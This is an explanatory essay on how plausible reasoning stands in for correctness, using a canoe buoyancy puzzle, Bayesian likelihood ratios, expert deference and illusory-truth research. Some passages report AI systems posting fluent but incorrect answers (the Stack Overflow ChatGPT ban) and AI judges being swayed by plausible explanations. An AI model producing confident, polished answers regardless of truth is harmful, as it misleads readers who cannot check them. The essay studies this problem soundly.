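# Persuasive but wrong: how plausible argument stands in for correctness in online comments and AI explanations

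## What makes a comment persuasive but wrong

A persuasive but wrong comment convinces readers of a false conclusion because its reasoning looks good. Its writer may sincerely believe it. The problem arises when people cannot check a claim themselves and instead judge it by the quality of the argument. This happens on discussion sites such as Reddit and Hacker News, on programming question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, and in explanations written by AI systems.

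### The stone in the canoe

An old physics puzzle shows how a comment can be persuasive but wrong. A canoe carrying a 30 kg stone floats on a closed pond. Someone throws the stone overboard and it sinks. Does the water level rise, fall or stay the same?

A commenter might answer, "The level rises. In the canoe, the stone sat above the water and took up no room in the pond. Now it lies on the bottom and pushes water aside, just as a person does when getting into a bath."

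Most of that is right, but the commenter has forgotten about the canoe. The stone does now take up room in the water, and everyone has seen bathwater rise when someone gets in. The comment explains the effect from its cause in everyday words, and a reader who follows it feels they have worked it out.

A floating object pushes aside, or displaces, its own weight of water. With the stone aboard, the canoe displaces an extra 30 kg of water, which is 30 litres. If the stone weighs 3 kg per litre, its volume is 10 litres, so it displaces only 10 litres on the bottom of the pond. Total displacement drops by 20 litres, so the water level falls. On a pond of 100 square metres, it falls by a fifth of a millimetre, too little to see from the bank.

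The University of Maryland demonstrates the effect with a toy boat and a lead weight in an aquarium. Its physicists say many middle-school students can recite the rules (a floating body displaces its weight, a submerged body its volume) without ever having been taught exactly what "displacement" means. Stony Brook University's *Buoyancy*, a sheet for lecturers running the same demonstration, recommends asking the class to vote first.

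People also give reasons for wrong answers to the puzzle. In *today's physics brain teaser*, sigma (2005) put a version of it to a forum for Ford truck owners. Four minutes later, a member replied that the level would not change because the rocks would counterbalance the mass the boat lost. The same member added, correctly, that moving the rocks to the shore would lower the water. Someone else thought the water would get deeper, but admitted their physics was shaky. Another member agreed with the first reply, on the careful-sounding condition that the pond had straight sides. The right answer came after two hours, from someone who had got the problem wrong the day before. The member who had specified straight sides then reported "i was wrong" after floating four quarters in a plastic cup, marking the waterline with tape and moving the coins into the water.

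### Persuasive, plausible, valid, sound, correct

A comment is *persuasive* if it moves readers towards its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. It is *plausible* if it seems likely to be right to someone who has not checked it. The two usually go together, though a reader with a stake in the other answer may find a comment plausible without being persuaded. A comment is *correct* if its conclusion is true, whatever readers think of it, so "The level falls" is correct even if the whole forum votes against it.

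Logicians use two further words for the argument itself. By the definitions in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, an argument is *valid* if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. Here is the canoe comment with its steps written out:

1. The canoe displaces the same amount of water with the stone aboard as without it.
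2. On the bottom, the stone displaces 10 litres.
3. When the total amount of displaced water grows, the level rises.
4. So the level rises.

This argument is valid, so checking the reasoning won't reveal a mistake. But it is unsound, because premise 1, which the commenter never stated, is false by 30 litres. To catch the mistake, a reader has to supply the missing premise and then know something about boats.

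Bad arguments can reach correct conclusions too. Suppose a rival commenter writes that the level falls because the canoe is now lighter and displaces less water. The premise and conclusion are both true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument leaves out the 10 litres of water that the stone itself displaces. By the same reasoning, throwing a log overboard would also lower the level, but the level stays the same because the log floats and still displaces its own weight in water. So a flaw in an argument doesn't prove that its conclusion is false, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Anyone who grades explanations therefore has to grade both the reasoning and the answer.

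"Plausible" is the most ambiguous of the five words. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), a study of how AI models handle conflicting information, separates three senses of it. A text has empirical plausibility if its claims fit established science, domain plausibility if it uses expert vocabulary and writing conventions, and structural plausibility if it is coherent and supplies a mechanism. The researchers had AI models score texts on each, and told them to ignore whether the claims were true when scoring the last two. A reader who knows no physics is in much the same position, able to judge the vocabulary and structure but not whether the claims are true. The canoe comment would score well on structure because it is coherent and has a mechanism.

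### Honest error, lying and bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986) sorts speakers by their attitude to the truth. Honest people say what they believe. Liars say what they believe to be false, and therefore have to keep track of the truth to lead others away from it. Bullshitters do not care whether what they say is true. They choose their statements to suit some other purpose, such as looking patriotic, and hide this indifference. Their statements may happen to be true, but Frankfurt compares them to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy of the real thing and is still fake because of where it came from.

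Frankfurt later accepted that lying and bullshitting overlap. An advertiser who would say anything to sell a product, and who knows its faults, is doing both. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, explore a test that can handle such cases. Under this test, the truth is not guiding what a speaker says if they would have said the same thing, for the same reasons, while believing the opposite.

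By this test, the canoe commenter is honest but mistaken, because if they had come to believe that the level falls, they would have written that it falls. Someone who only wanted votes would have posted whichever answer sounded better. Trolls, who post to provoke a reaction, may not care which answer is true, or may enjoy spreading a falsehood for its own sake, like the children in one of Stokke and Fallis's examples who send a stranger the wrong way to the library for fun.

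All of these people could post the same words. Frankfurt observes that whether a statement is a lie depends on the speaker's state of mind, but a reader has only the statement. A reader who wants to know about the pond doesn't need to know the commenter's motive anyway. Motive starts to matter when somebody posts a correction. The forum member with the quarters withdrew the claim, which a troll probably wouldn't do.

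The line between honest error and bullshit is also less clear than these definitions suggest. Frankfurt thought bullshit unavoidable whenever circumstances make people talk about things they do not know, and open comment sections encourage this. Dan Luu's *Cocktail party ideas* describes programmers who confidently explain how to fix other fields without knowing which problems the people in those fields have to solve. They presumably believe what they say, but they have done little to find out whether it is true. Their ignorance may even improve their writing, because an explanation that leaves out those problems is shorter and cleaner.

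### Why a good argument for a false claim does more harm

Readers of a reply that reads, in full, "it goes up, obviously" learn that one stranger thinks so, and give it about that much weight. They do not discount the canoe comment, because it offers reasoning and shows none of the usual signs of unreliability. It also leaves them with a mechanism they can repeat in the next thread in their own words, with no trace of where they got it. Only people who already know that a loaded canoe displaces more water can see the fault, so the comment misleads the people who needed an explanation.

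Plato described this division of the audience in his *Gorgias*, which is available in English at the Perseus Digital Library. The orator Gorgias claims that an orator will be more convincing than a doctor even on matters of health. Socrates gets him to concede that an orator who knows no medicine can manage this only in front of a crowd, meaning people who don't know medicine either, and that people who do know it would find the doctor more convincing.

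Readers may still be right to take arguments into account. In *Arguments*, Vasu Menon grants that ideas can win through rhetoric, through simplicity or because the audience lacks background, but recommends moving to the winning side as a general habit because it should lead people to better beliefs over time. Whether that is good advice depends on how often false claims come with arguments as good as those for true claims, which is an empirical question.

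In *What I've Learned from Hacker News*, Paul Graham (2009) argued that the dumb joke, not the long but mistaken argument, was the most dangerous kind of stupid comment, because people answer jokes with more jokes. After two years of running Hacker News, which he founded, he reported that long but mistaken arguments were "actually quite rare" and that comment length correlated strongly with quality, though he gave no counts. He was worried about how bad comments affect the conversation around them, whereas the canoe comment harms what people believe about ponds. If he was right that such arguments are rare, readers had good reason to trust long, reasoned comments, and that trust made them more likely to believe the few that were wrong.

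### The same position, with an AI

When Graham was writing, a long argument took effort to compose. ChatGPT removed that effort. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and on 5 December Stack Overflow's moderators banned answers written with it. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes their original reasons: the answers were often incorrect, they "typically look like they might be good", and they were very easy to produce. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) keeps this reasoning and applies the ban to all generative AI. The moderators add that people had posted thousands of such answers, and that it often took a detailed read by an expert to establish that an answer was bad. The volunteers who look after quality on the site could not keep up.

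In *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, a member of the Python programming language's forum wrote that human posts usually have patterns that let people tell a good answer from a misleading one, but that ChatGPT's posts had the form of a good answer whether or not they had the substance.

The complaint about error rates dates from the models of 2022, and current models can solve the canoe puzzle. *Rocky Waters* (2026), a solution that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro wrote in September 2026, concludes that the water level falls, works through an example with a rock three times as dense as water, and states the assumption that the rock sinks. One success on a well-known puzzle is weak evidence about harder questions. But even if AI explanations are now right far more often than not, a reader who knows nothing about buoyancy will find *Rocky Waters* convincing, and would have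 found the bathwater argument convincing too.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that people accept an answer without judging it. The paper treats this condition as independent of error rates, which seems right as a description of the reader. Error rates still determine how much damage follows. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 99 times in 100 will end up with one false belief in every hundred, and the false answer will come in the same prose as the others. The paper also attributes the condition to a lack of internal machinery for verification, which fits a model answering from memory better than one that runs code before it answers.

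A person asking an AI system can be in a worse position to judge an answer than the readers of the truck forum. Those readers could compare answers from four people, one of whom admitted doubt, and they eventually saw photographs of a cup. The person using the AI system typically has one finished argument from one source, on a question they didn't know the answer to. If they ask for more detail, they get more argument. Sometimes they can check the facts independently by running the program, looking up the reference or floating some coins. When they can't, or don't bother, they judge the explanation by how it reads. AI models that grade other models' answers are often in the same position.

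### Kinds of evidence

Judging how serious this problem is requires several kinds of evidence. Probability theory can show how much a convincing argument should change a reader's belief, once somebody has measured how often true and false claims come with convincing arguments. In laboratory experiments, researchers know the right answers and decide who reads what, so they can show that an argument caused a change of mind, although the setting is artificial. Records of discussion sites show what large numbers of real readers vote for, but they can show whether those readers favor correct answers only where somebody has checked the answers separately. Reported cases trace how a particular error spread and how long it took to correct, but people tend to report the striking ones, so cases are a poor guide to how common the problem is.

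An explanation may help readers tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, or it may just make them accept more answers. Experiments with readers can separate these effects. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), the more convincing users found an explanation, the worse they became at detecting wrong answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested AI models that grade answers about images, and found that they rejected fewer wrong answers when a plausible explanation came with them. Results from particular models may not carry over to later models or to people.

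## What a convincing argument is worth as evidence

Suppose someone reads the canoe comment, can't fault it, and is convinced. That is evidence for its claim about the pond only if arguments for true claims convince this reader more often than arguments for false claims do.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief when evidence comes in, combines those two rates. Write P(true) for the reader's belief in the claim before reading, known as the prior, and P(true | convinced) for the belief they should hold after finding the argument convincing. Then

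P(true | convinced) = P(convinced | true) × P(true) ÷ P(convinced)

The same equation holds with "false" in place of "true". Dividing the first version by the second removes P(convinced) and leaves

P(true | convinced) ÷ P(false | convinced) = [P(true) ÷ P(false)] × [P(convinced | true) ÷ P(convinced | false)]

After reading an argument, the odds that a claim is true equal the odds before reading times the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often a sign appears when a claim is true than when it is false.

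Suppose people can argue convincingly for 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, a ratio of 2. A reader who thinks a claim is 30% likely to be true has odds of 3 to 7. A convincing argument doubles those odds to 6 to 7, or a probability of 46%. So even after finding nothing wrong with the argument, the reader should still think the claim is more likely false than true. If people could argue convincingly for the same share of false claims as true ones, the ratio would be 1 and the reader should stay at 30%, however good the argument seemed.

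An argument that fails to convince is evidence too. On the same figures, 20% of true claims and 60% of false ones come with unconvincing arguments, so a failure to convince cuts the odds that the claim is true to a third of what they were and lowers the reader's belief from 30% to 12.5%. The argument will convince this reader 52% of the time and fail 48%, and the two resulting beliefs, weighted by those chances, average 30%, which is where the reader started. A reader who expects an article to leave them more confident on average is therefore making a mistake somewhere.

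The figures of 80% and 40% are only illustrative. The real rates depend on the reader and the subject. A naval architect would see through nearly every false account of the canoe, so if an account convinces a naval architect, that is strong evidence that it's correct. If the same account convinces someone who has never thought about displacement, that may be no evidence at all.

### Selection among arguments and readers

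In a thread of 20 comments where 5 are correct, these rates mean that 4 of the correct comments and 6 of the 15 wrong ones are convincing. A reader who skips the unconvincing comments raises the share that are correct from 25% to 40%. But most of the convincing comments are still wrong, because the thread started with three times as many wrong comments as correct ones.

A convincing argument is weaker evidence if somebody has picked it as the best of several. Suppose five people each try to argue for the same claim, their attempts succeed or fail independently, and the reader sees only the most convincing one. At least one of the five will be convincing for 99.97% of true claims (1 − 0.2⁵) and for 92% of false ones (1 − 0.6⁵). The likelihood ratio drops from 2 to 1.08, so a reader who gave the claim a 30% chance of being true should raise that to only 32%. Showing only the best argument hides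 the failed attempts, which carry much of the information. A reader who saw all five attempts, and found four convincing and one not, could go from 30% to 70%.

Readers also select themselves. The economist Philip Trammell has described how, when an unusual claim rests on a long chain of arguments, only people who find the first round compelling stay to hear the second. Suppose the case has five steps and 80% of readers accept each one, independently of the others. Only about a third of readers (0.8⁵) reach the end. They will notice that nearly everyone who knows the whole argument believes it, and that each sceptic rejected a step that four out of five people accept. Both observations would hold even if the conclusion were false.

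The same pattern would appear if the claim were true, since people who can't follow a difficult subject leave the discussion. So the pattern is no reason to reject a claim. It only means that agreement among the people deepest in a discussion, whether they are philosophers or the last six posters in a thread, is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Discriminability and the decision criterion

Readers can become more willing to accept claims without getting any better at telling true ones from false ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments made under uncertainty, measures the two separately. It treats every argument as having some degree of convincingness for the reader, with true claims scoring higher on average, and it assumes the reader accepts whatever scores above a threshold. Let H be the share of correct claims the reader accepts and W the share of wrong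 ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(W)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(W)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. *Discriminability*, d′, is how well the reader tells correct claims from wrong ones, and is 0 for someone who accepts both equally often. The *decision criterion*, c, is how much it takes to convince the reader, so a lower value means the reader accepts claims more readily.

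At the rates used so far, a reader who accepts every convincing argument accepts 80% of correct claims (H) and 40% of wrong ones (W). The z values are 0.84 and −0.25, so d′ is 1.09 and the criterion c is −0.29. Now suppose someone rewrites all the arguments in smoother prose, and the reader's acceptance rises to 90% for correct claims and 57.4% for wrong ones. The z values become 1.28 and 0.19, so c falls to −0.73 while d′ stays at 1.09.

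The reader will probably feel better informed, because more of what they read now makes sense to them. Out of 100 claims, 30 of which are true, they used to accept 24 true ones and 28 false ones, and now accept 27 and 40. They used to judge 66 of the 100 claims correctly, including the false ones they rejected, and now judge 57 correctly. The likelihood ratio of a convincing argument has fallen from 2 to less than 1.6.

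Accepting claims more readily doesn't always make people less accurate. If 70 of the 100 claims were true, the same shift would raise the number of correct judgments from 74 to 76. So an experiment that reports only how often people reached the right answer can show an improvement just because the explanations made people agree more often and most of the answers were right. To rule that out, researchers have to report acceptance of correct and wrong answers separately, as some have done when measuring shifts in c among AI judges.

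### When more voters make it worse

A crowd can correct for the gullibility of its members under some conditions. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved what is now called the Condorcet jury theorem. If voters choose independently between two answers, and each is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

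The same arithmetic works in reverse. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only when at least 51 of the 101 go against the odds, and the probability of that is

Σ (from k = 51 to 101) of C(101, k) × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 2%

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 101. With 11 such voters the figure is about 25%, so adding people makes things steadily worse. Ordinary ignorance wouldn't do this, because people who guess at random between two answers are right half the time. Voters fall below half when something pulls them towards the wrong answer, and a persuasive but wrong comment can do exactly that.

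Voters in a thread are rarely independent, because they have read the same comments and their votes tend to follow earlier ones. Copying would make the bad crowd's majority somewhat more accurate. If 100 people followed the 101st, the majority would be right 40% of the time. But copying would also reduce a good crowd's accuracy to that of a single voter.

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out how much a second opinion adds. If X and Y both believe a claim, the likelihood ratio for the two beliefs together is the ratio for X's belief alone, multiplied by

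P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is false)

A disciple who believes whatever the guru says will agree with probability 1 whether the guru is right or wrong, so the disciple's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, or 40%, if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

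A second person's agreement counts as evidence only if that person might have caught X's mistake, either by looking for themselves, like the forum member with the quarters, or by testing X's reasons against objections X hadn't considered. If fifty people upvote the canoe comment because they too have forgotten about the canoe, their votes are almost no evidence that the comment is right, even though each of them has followed the reasoning and sincerely finds it good.

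### Ignoring arguments altogether

In Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history and finding it obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander decided to stop evaluating such arguments and accept what professors of archaeology believe. He argues that when false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, convincingness is no evidence (its likelihood ratio is 1), and the right Bayesian response is to ignore it and keep the prior.

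The essay goes beyond restating Bayes' rule by showing how Alexander found the ratio. As he read more crackpots, one after another seemed to have proven a different theory of what lay behind the story of Noah's Flood: the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilization, giant waves from a meteor strike. At most one of these can be right, so Alexander had found the arguments for at least three false theories convincing. Readers can run the same test on themselves in any field, without knowing which theory, if any, is true.

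The example figures lend the policy some support. Of 100 claims of which 30 are true, the reader who accepted every convincing argument judged 66 correctly. A reader who ignored all arguments and rejected every claim would judge 70 correctly, but would never accept any of the 30 true ones. A reader who could grade arguments finely enough to accept only the most convincing, about 41% of the true claims and 9% of the false ones, would have the same d′ of 1.09 as the first reader and would judge 76 correctly. So when true claims are scarce, a higher threshold gets better results than either accepting every convincing argument or rejecting everything, provided that d′ is above zero. Alexander's d′ was apparently close to zero with Velikovsky.

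Alexander limits the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in unfamiliar fields, and admits that it has a drawback. People who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists, Velikovskians or homeopaths, but they are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. Someone who treats every argument as having a ratio of 1 will never move from their prior, so if they took it from a mistaken consensus, no argument can correct it. They have to wait for the consensus to change, which can happen only if some of its members still listen to arguments.

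The philosopher Jeremy Fantl has defended something similar to Alexander's policy. He argues that people can still know something even if they can't find the flaw in a clever argument against it, because the best explanation may be that a clever person has made a misleading argument. *Let Me Think About It More* (Ballantyne, 2024) questions Fantl's further claim that knowledge survives more easily in this way when the person is an amateur. That claim is open to question because, although an amateur's failure to find a flaw is weak evidence that none exists, the amateur's original belief usually has less support too.

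Alexander later attacked a blanket refusal to engage with such arguments in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, which opens with a teenage belief in a modern version of the Atlantis story. A follow-up on the same blog quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who saw some truth in the refusal. Aaronson gets daily emails from cranks with theories about quantum mechanics or P = NP, one of the central open questions of computer science.

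Aaronson knows those subjects well, so the problem here is the low prior. If one such email in a thousand is right, a convincing argument with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the chance to about one in five hundred. To justify reading on, an email would need much stronger evidence, such as a computer-checked proof. A reader can reasonably leave most of these emails unread and still be willing to change their mind.

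### When the conclusion came first

Many arguers choose their conclusion before they look for reasons. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) discusses a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. In the original version of the story, two owners each have a box, one of which holds the diamond, and the arguer works for whichever owner pays more. The arguer writes the conclusion at the bottom of the page, then lists signs that support it above. The signs added afterwards can't change how often arguers who work this way are right. If the owners know no more than anyone else about where the diamond is, the conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more.

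The reasons above the bottom line may still be informative. In Yudkowsky's puzzle, the arguer says only true things but leaves some out, so the listener has to allow for the omissions. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, a follow-up post on selective reporting, describes a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads.

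If the reporter picked those three flips before seeing how they landed, each report doubles the odds that the coin favors heads, so a listener who started at 50% should end up 89% confident that it does. But if the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the listener's confidence should drop to 6%. The same three true reports support opposite conclusions, depending on how the reporter chose them.

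A hired arguer's case is still worth something as evidence. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) replies that a convincing argument is hard to make, and that for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources can't make one. When an arguer succeeds, the listener learns that good arguments for the claim exist, which is more often the case for true claims. dkl9 adds that anyone for whom this doesn't hold is "convinced by the wrong things".

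Alexander, who admits that false claims about ancient history have convinced him, could accept all of that reasoning. The two agree on the formula and disagree only about how often false claims convince people, a rate that can differ between subjects such as buoyancy, Bronze Age chronology and Python code.

In the comments under the post, Yudkowsky traces how the listener's belief should change during the speech. It starts at 50% and rises with the arguer's first point, which rules out the possibility that there were no points to make. It keeps rising as more points arrive, then drops sharply when the arguer says "Therefore", because the listener now knows that no more are coming. Another commenter worked out that the listener should end up back at 50% if the case is exactly as good as this arguer would make when the evidence is balanced, and higher only if the case is better than that.

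Someone else objected that an arguer who understood this could cheat by making a deliberately weak case for one box while secretly working for the other. The calculation therefore works only if the listener knows which side the arguer is on, and readers of anonymous comments often don't.

The economist Bryan Caplan offered a rule of thumb for judging arguments in a 2019 post on Econlib. When someone sends an article arguing for X, the reader should ask whether it is stronger or weaker than expected. If it is weaker, they should believe X less than before. A brilliant friend kept sending Caplan links in favor of social justice activism, and he thought less of the movement because even this friend couldn't defend it well.

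The likelihood ratio shows what the rule gets right. The table compares two invented arguers addressing a reader who initially thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true. The skilled arguer can make almost any claim sound convincing, while the plain one struggles unless the facts support it.

| Arguer | Convinces when the claim is true | Convinces when it is false | Belief after a convincing argument | Belief after an unconvincing one |
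|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |
| Plain | 50% | 10% | 68% | 19% |

One of Caplan's readers complained that by this rule the most brilliant people would be the least effective at convincing anyone. That is true within the table, and it is sensible, because a skilled arguer would probably succeed whether or not they were right, so their success is little evidence that they are. Brilliant people may be right more often, but then we should be persuaded by their track record, even if they give no reasons. An AI system that can write a good case for either side of a question is in the skilled arguer's position, unless something besides the writing ties its conclusions to the truth.

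Another reader, Peter Gerdes, had a better objection. He wrote that people virtually never make the best case they can, and that what they post on social media mostly serves to gain status and build coalitions. If the friend's links were meant to please allies, they would be equally weak whether or not the cause was right, so Caplan could learn nothing from their weakness. The same problem applies to Caplan's suggestion that falling silent is, on average, an admission of defeat. A father pointed out in the comments that he stops arguing with his three-year-old daughter for other reasons.

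### Choosing between experts, or deferring to them

Readers who can't judge an argument may be able to judge the person making it. Goldman lists five things a novice could use to decide between two experts who disagree: the arguments themselves, agreement from other experts, credentials and appraisals by third parties, signs of bias, and track records.

Novices find it hard to use the arguments directly, because the arguments rest on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice has no way of knowing. But if one expert answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence of who knows more, even for a novice who can't tell whether the answers are good. Quickness and smoothness are much weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them regardless of what they know. When a comment has no replies, the reader can judge only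 its polish. The truck owners' thread about the boat offered a little more evidence, because people in it disagreed.

Evidence of bias is often easier to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions about the drug, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap could arise because companies choose to test the drugs they expect to work. Still, 19 out of 20 company-funded studies avoided an unfavorable conclusion, so seeing one that does should hardly change readers' minds about the drug.

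Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Goldman argues that novices can use them, even though they can't judge an expert's answer when it is given, because they can sometimes check it later. In the year 2000, only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day can look up and see. A car owner who couldn't have diagnosed the engine can hear that it runs after the repair. This method requires that the answer eventually become checkable and that somebody record which experts were right. Goldman grants that a juror, for example, has no opportunity to look up the records of rival witnesses.

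The philosopher Michael Huemer wants novices to rely on experts more heavily than that. In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), he compares three strategies for a person of ordinary ability who wants true beliefs about a public controversy. "Credulity" means adopting whatever most experts believe, "skepticism" means giving up on the question, and "critical thinking" means weighing the arguments for oneself without relying on anyone's authority. Huemer argues that critical thinking is never the best of the three. If the experts agree, he says, credulity is best, because a novice who disagrees with them is probably the one who is mistaken. If the experts are divided, the novice should suspend judgment, because people with every advantage have failed to settle the matter and the novice probably won't settle it either.

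Huemer compares this to owning two measuring devices, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Anyone who could use only one would choose the better one, even if the other were their own eyes. But they could also use both. If the devices make errors independently and either answer is equally likely at the start, then when they agree, they are right 86% of the time. When they disagree, the better device is still right 73% of the time. So a novice's own judgment can reasonably change how confident they are in the expert's verdict, but should never overturn it. Huemer grants that an ideal reasoner would gain from the extra information, but expects real people to give their own impressions too much weight and lose more than they gain.

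The weak point in deferring to experts is that a novice must first work out who the experts are and whether they agree. Vaidya (2013) argues against Huemer that rational assent always requires at least a minimal form of critical thinking. Cranks also have credentials and conferences, so deciding which consensus to defer to means weighing reasons. This doesn't justify a student in trying to settle gun control from first principles, but it does mean that readers who defer can still be misled by persuasive but wrong arguments about whom to trust.

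Huemer also allows exceptions. People have to think for themselves about private decisions that no expert has studied, and they may do better than the experts on a question that isn't very hard when bias has kept many of them from thinking critically about it. Much of what people ask online, such as why one particular program crashes, resembles the first exception because no expert has studied it.

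### The feeling of clarity

The philosopher Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, starts from the fact that people rarely have time to weigh arguments deliberately. Nobody can investigate everything fully, so people need some signal that they have thought about a matter enough. Nguyen suggests that they use feelings as this signal. They keep thinking while they feel confused and stop when the matter feels clear. This is a reasonable shortcut, since things often feel clear because one understands them.

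False ideas can also feel clear. People who understand something can easily sort new cases, see connections, produce explanations and pass them on to others. A system of ideas that makes all of this feel easy will seem like understanding even if it is false. Anyone who designs such a system has an advantage over honest explainers, because they can shape every part for ease without having to fit the facts. The system doesn't even have to hold up under examination, as long as it looks good enough that people don't examine it.

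Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories, which offer a quick explanation of nearly everything, and bureaucratic scores, which reduce something like quality of life to a single number. Nobody needs to intend the deception, and officials often create such scores for good administrative reasons. The canoe comment works the same way on a small scale. The reader feels they have worked out the answer just before they might have asked what effect the stone had while it was in the canoe.

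In signal detection terms, a reader can raise d′ by thinking for longer. A false sense of clarity lowers the threshold for accepting a claim and also ends the inquiry that would have improved the reader's judgment. *The dark side of clarity* (Nie, 2024) argues more strongly that, in certain cases, the experience of something seeming clear may compel people to believe it.

Nguyen presents the link between clarity and stopping as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. There is better evidence for the influence of a simpler, related property, *fluency*, which is how easily a text is read and understood. Nguyen cites studies in which people were more likely to believe a statement if it was familiar or printed in a more legible font. The psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach concluded from a Bayesian analysis that fluency is a good guide to truth when people meet more true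 statements than false ones, and a better guide as the proportion of true statements rises. They also found that people can change how they use fluency once they have evidence that it has misled them.

The subject determines whether that evidence ever appears. An engineer with a clear but mistaken theory of bridges will discover the error when the bridges fail. But people may never discover a similar error in their theory of morality or of how a society works, and Nguyen expects manipulators to prefer those subjects for that reason. A mistake about the pond could in principle be discovered by observation, as with the bridges, but the change in the water level is too small to notice.

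## Laboratory experiments on how readers judge arguments

Psychologists test whether an irrelevant feature of a text sways readers by writing two versions that differ only in that feature and randomly assigning each reader one of them. They have found several features that make claims more believable, or explanations more satisfying, without making them more likely to be true. Most of these effects are small. Other experiments test how well people judge whole arguments, and on some problems people are very hard to fool.

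### Repetition and ease of reading

People are more likely to believe a statement they have encountered before. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes one of the first experiments on this effect, in which Hasher and colleagues asked people to judge the validity of true and false statements. One of the false ones was "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". They asked again two and four weeks later, mixing some of the old statements with new ones. People rated the repeated statements, including the false ones, as more valid. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*.

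*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies, with 31,184 participants in total, on whether repeating a statement makes people rate it as truer. After correcting for the apparent absence of small studies with weak results, it estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (Hedges' g), so a typical repeated statement is rated truer than about 64% of new ones. Ratings rose by similar amounts for true and false statements, so repetition seems to make people more willing to call a statement true without making them better at telling true statements from false ones.

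Most of the 182 studies raised some concern about bias, usually because the researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) avoided that problem in *The Trajectory of Truth*, a registered report, which means the journal committed to publishing the study before the results existed. Their 567 participants gave repeated statements an average truth rating of 4.52 and new ones 4.14, and the effect appeared at every interval tested, from no delay to a month. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times, and perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions.

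This research usually uses trivia, according to *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, and researchers generally pick statements whose truth participants are unlikely to know. Ye and colleagues found a smaller effect for news headlines (g = 0.17). Still, Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite earlier experiments in which repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants already knew.

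The size of the effect depends heavily on the first encounter, as these averages from Ye and colleagues show:

| What participants did or learned when they first met a statement | Effect of repetition (g) |
|---|---|
| Took it in passively | 0.47 |
| Did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting it was | 0.42 |
| Judged whether it was true | 0.10 |
| Received a cue that it was false | −0.18 |

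Asking "is this true?" at the start removes most of the effect, but the protection seems to fade after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

The usual explanation for why repetition increases belief is fluency, the ease with which people take in a claim they have seen before. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people notice this ease more than its cause. Someone who has read the bathwater argument about the canoe once will find it easier to follow the next time, even in another commenter's words, since paraphrases worked about as well as exact repetition in the pooled studies.

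### Confidence

People also give more weight to opinions that others hold confidently, which psychologists call the *confidence heuristic*. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reviews the evidence. In a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek, pairs solved easy mathematical problems together. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted the right answer, and seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong adopted the wrong answer.

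Confidence was some evidence of correctness here, since the more confident person was right two times in three. But when the more confident person was wrong, at most five of 12 pairs reached the right answer through discussion, even though the problems were easy enough to check. That is a small sample. In a later study with similar problems, Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that confidence influenced discussions more than correctness did, partly because people who were the only ones with the right answer, but weren't sure of it, tended not to speak up.

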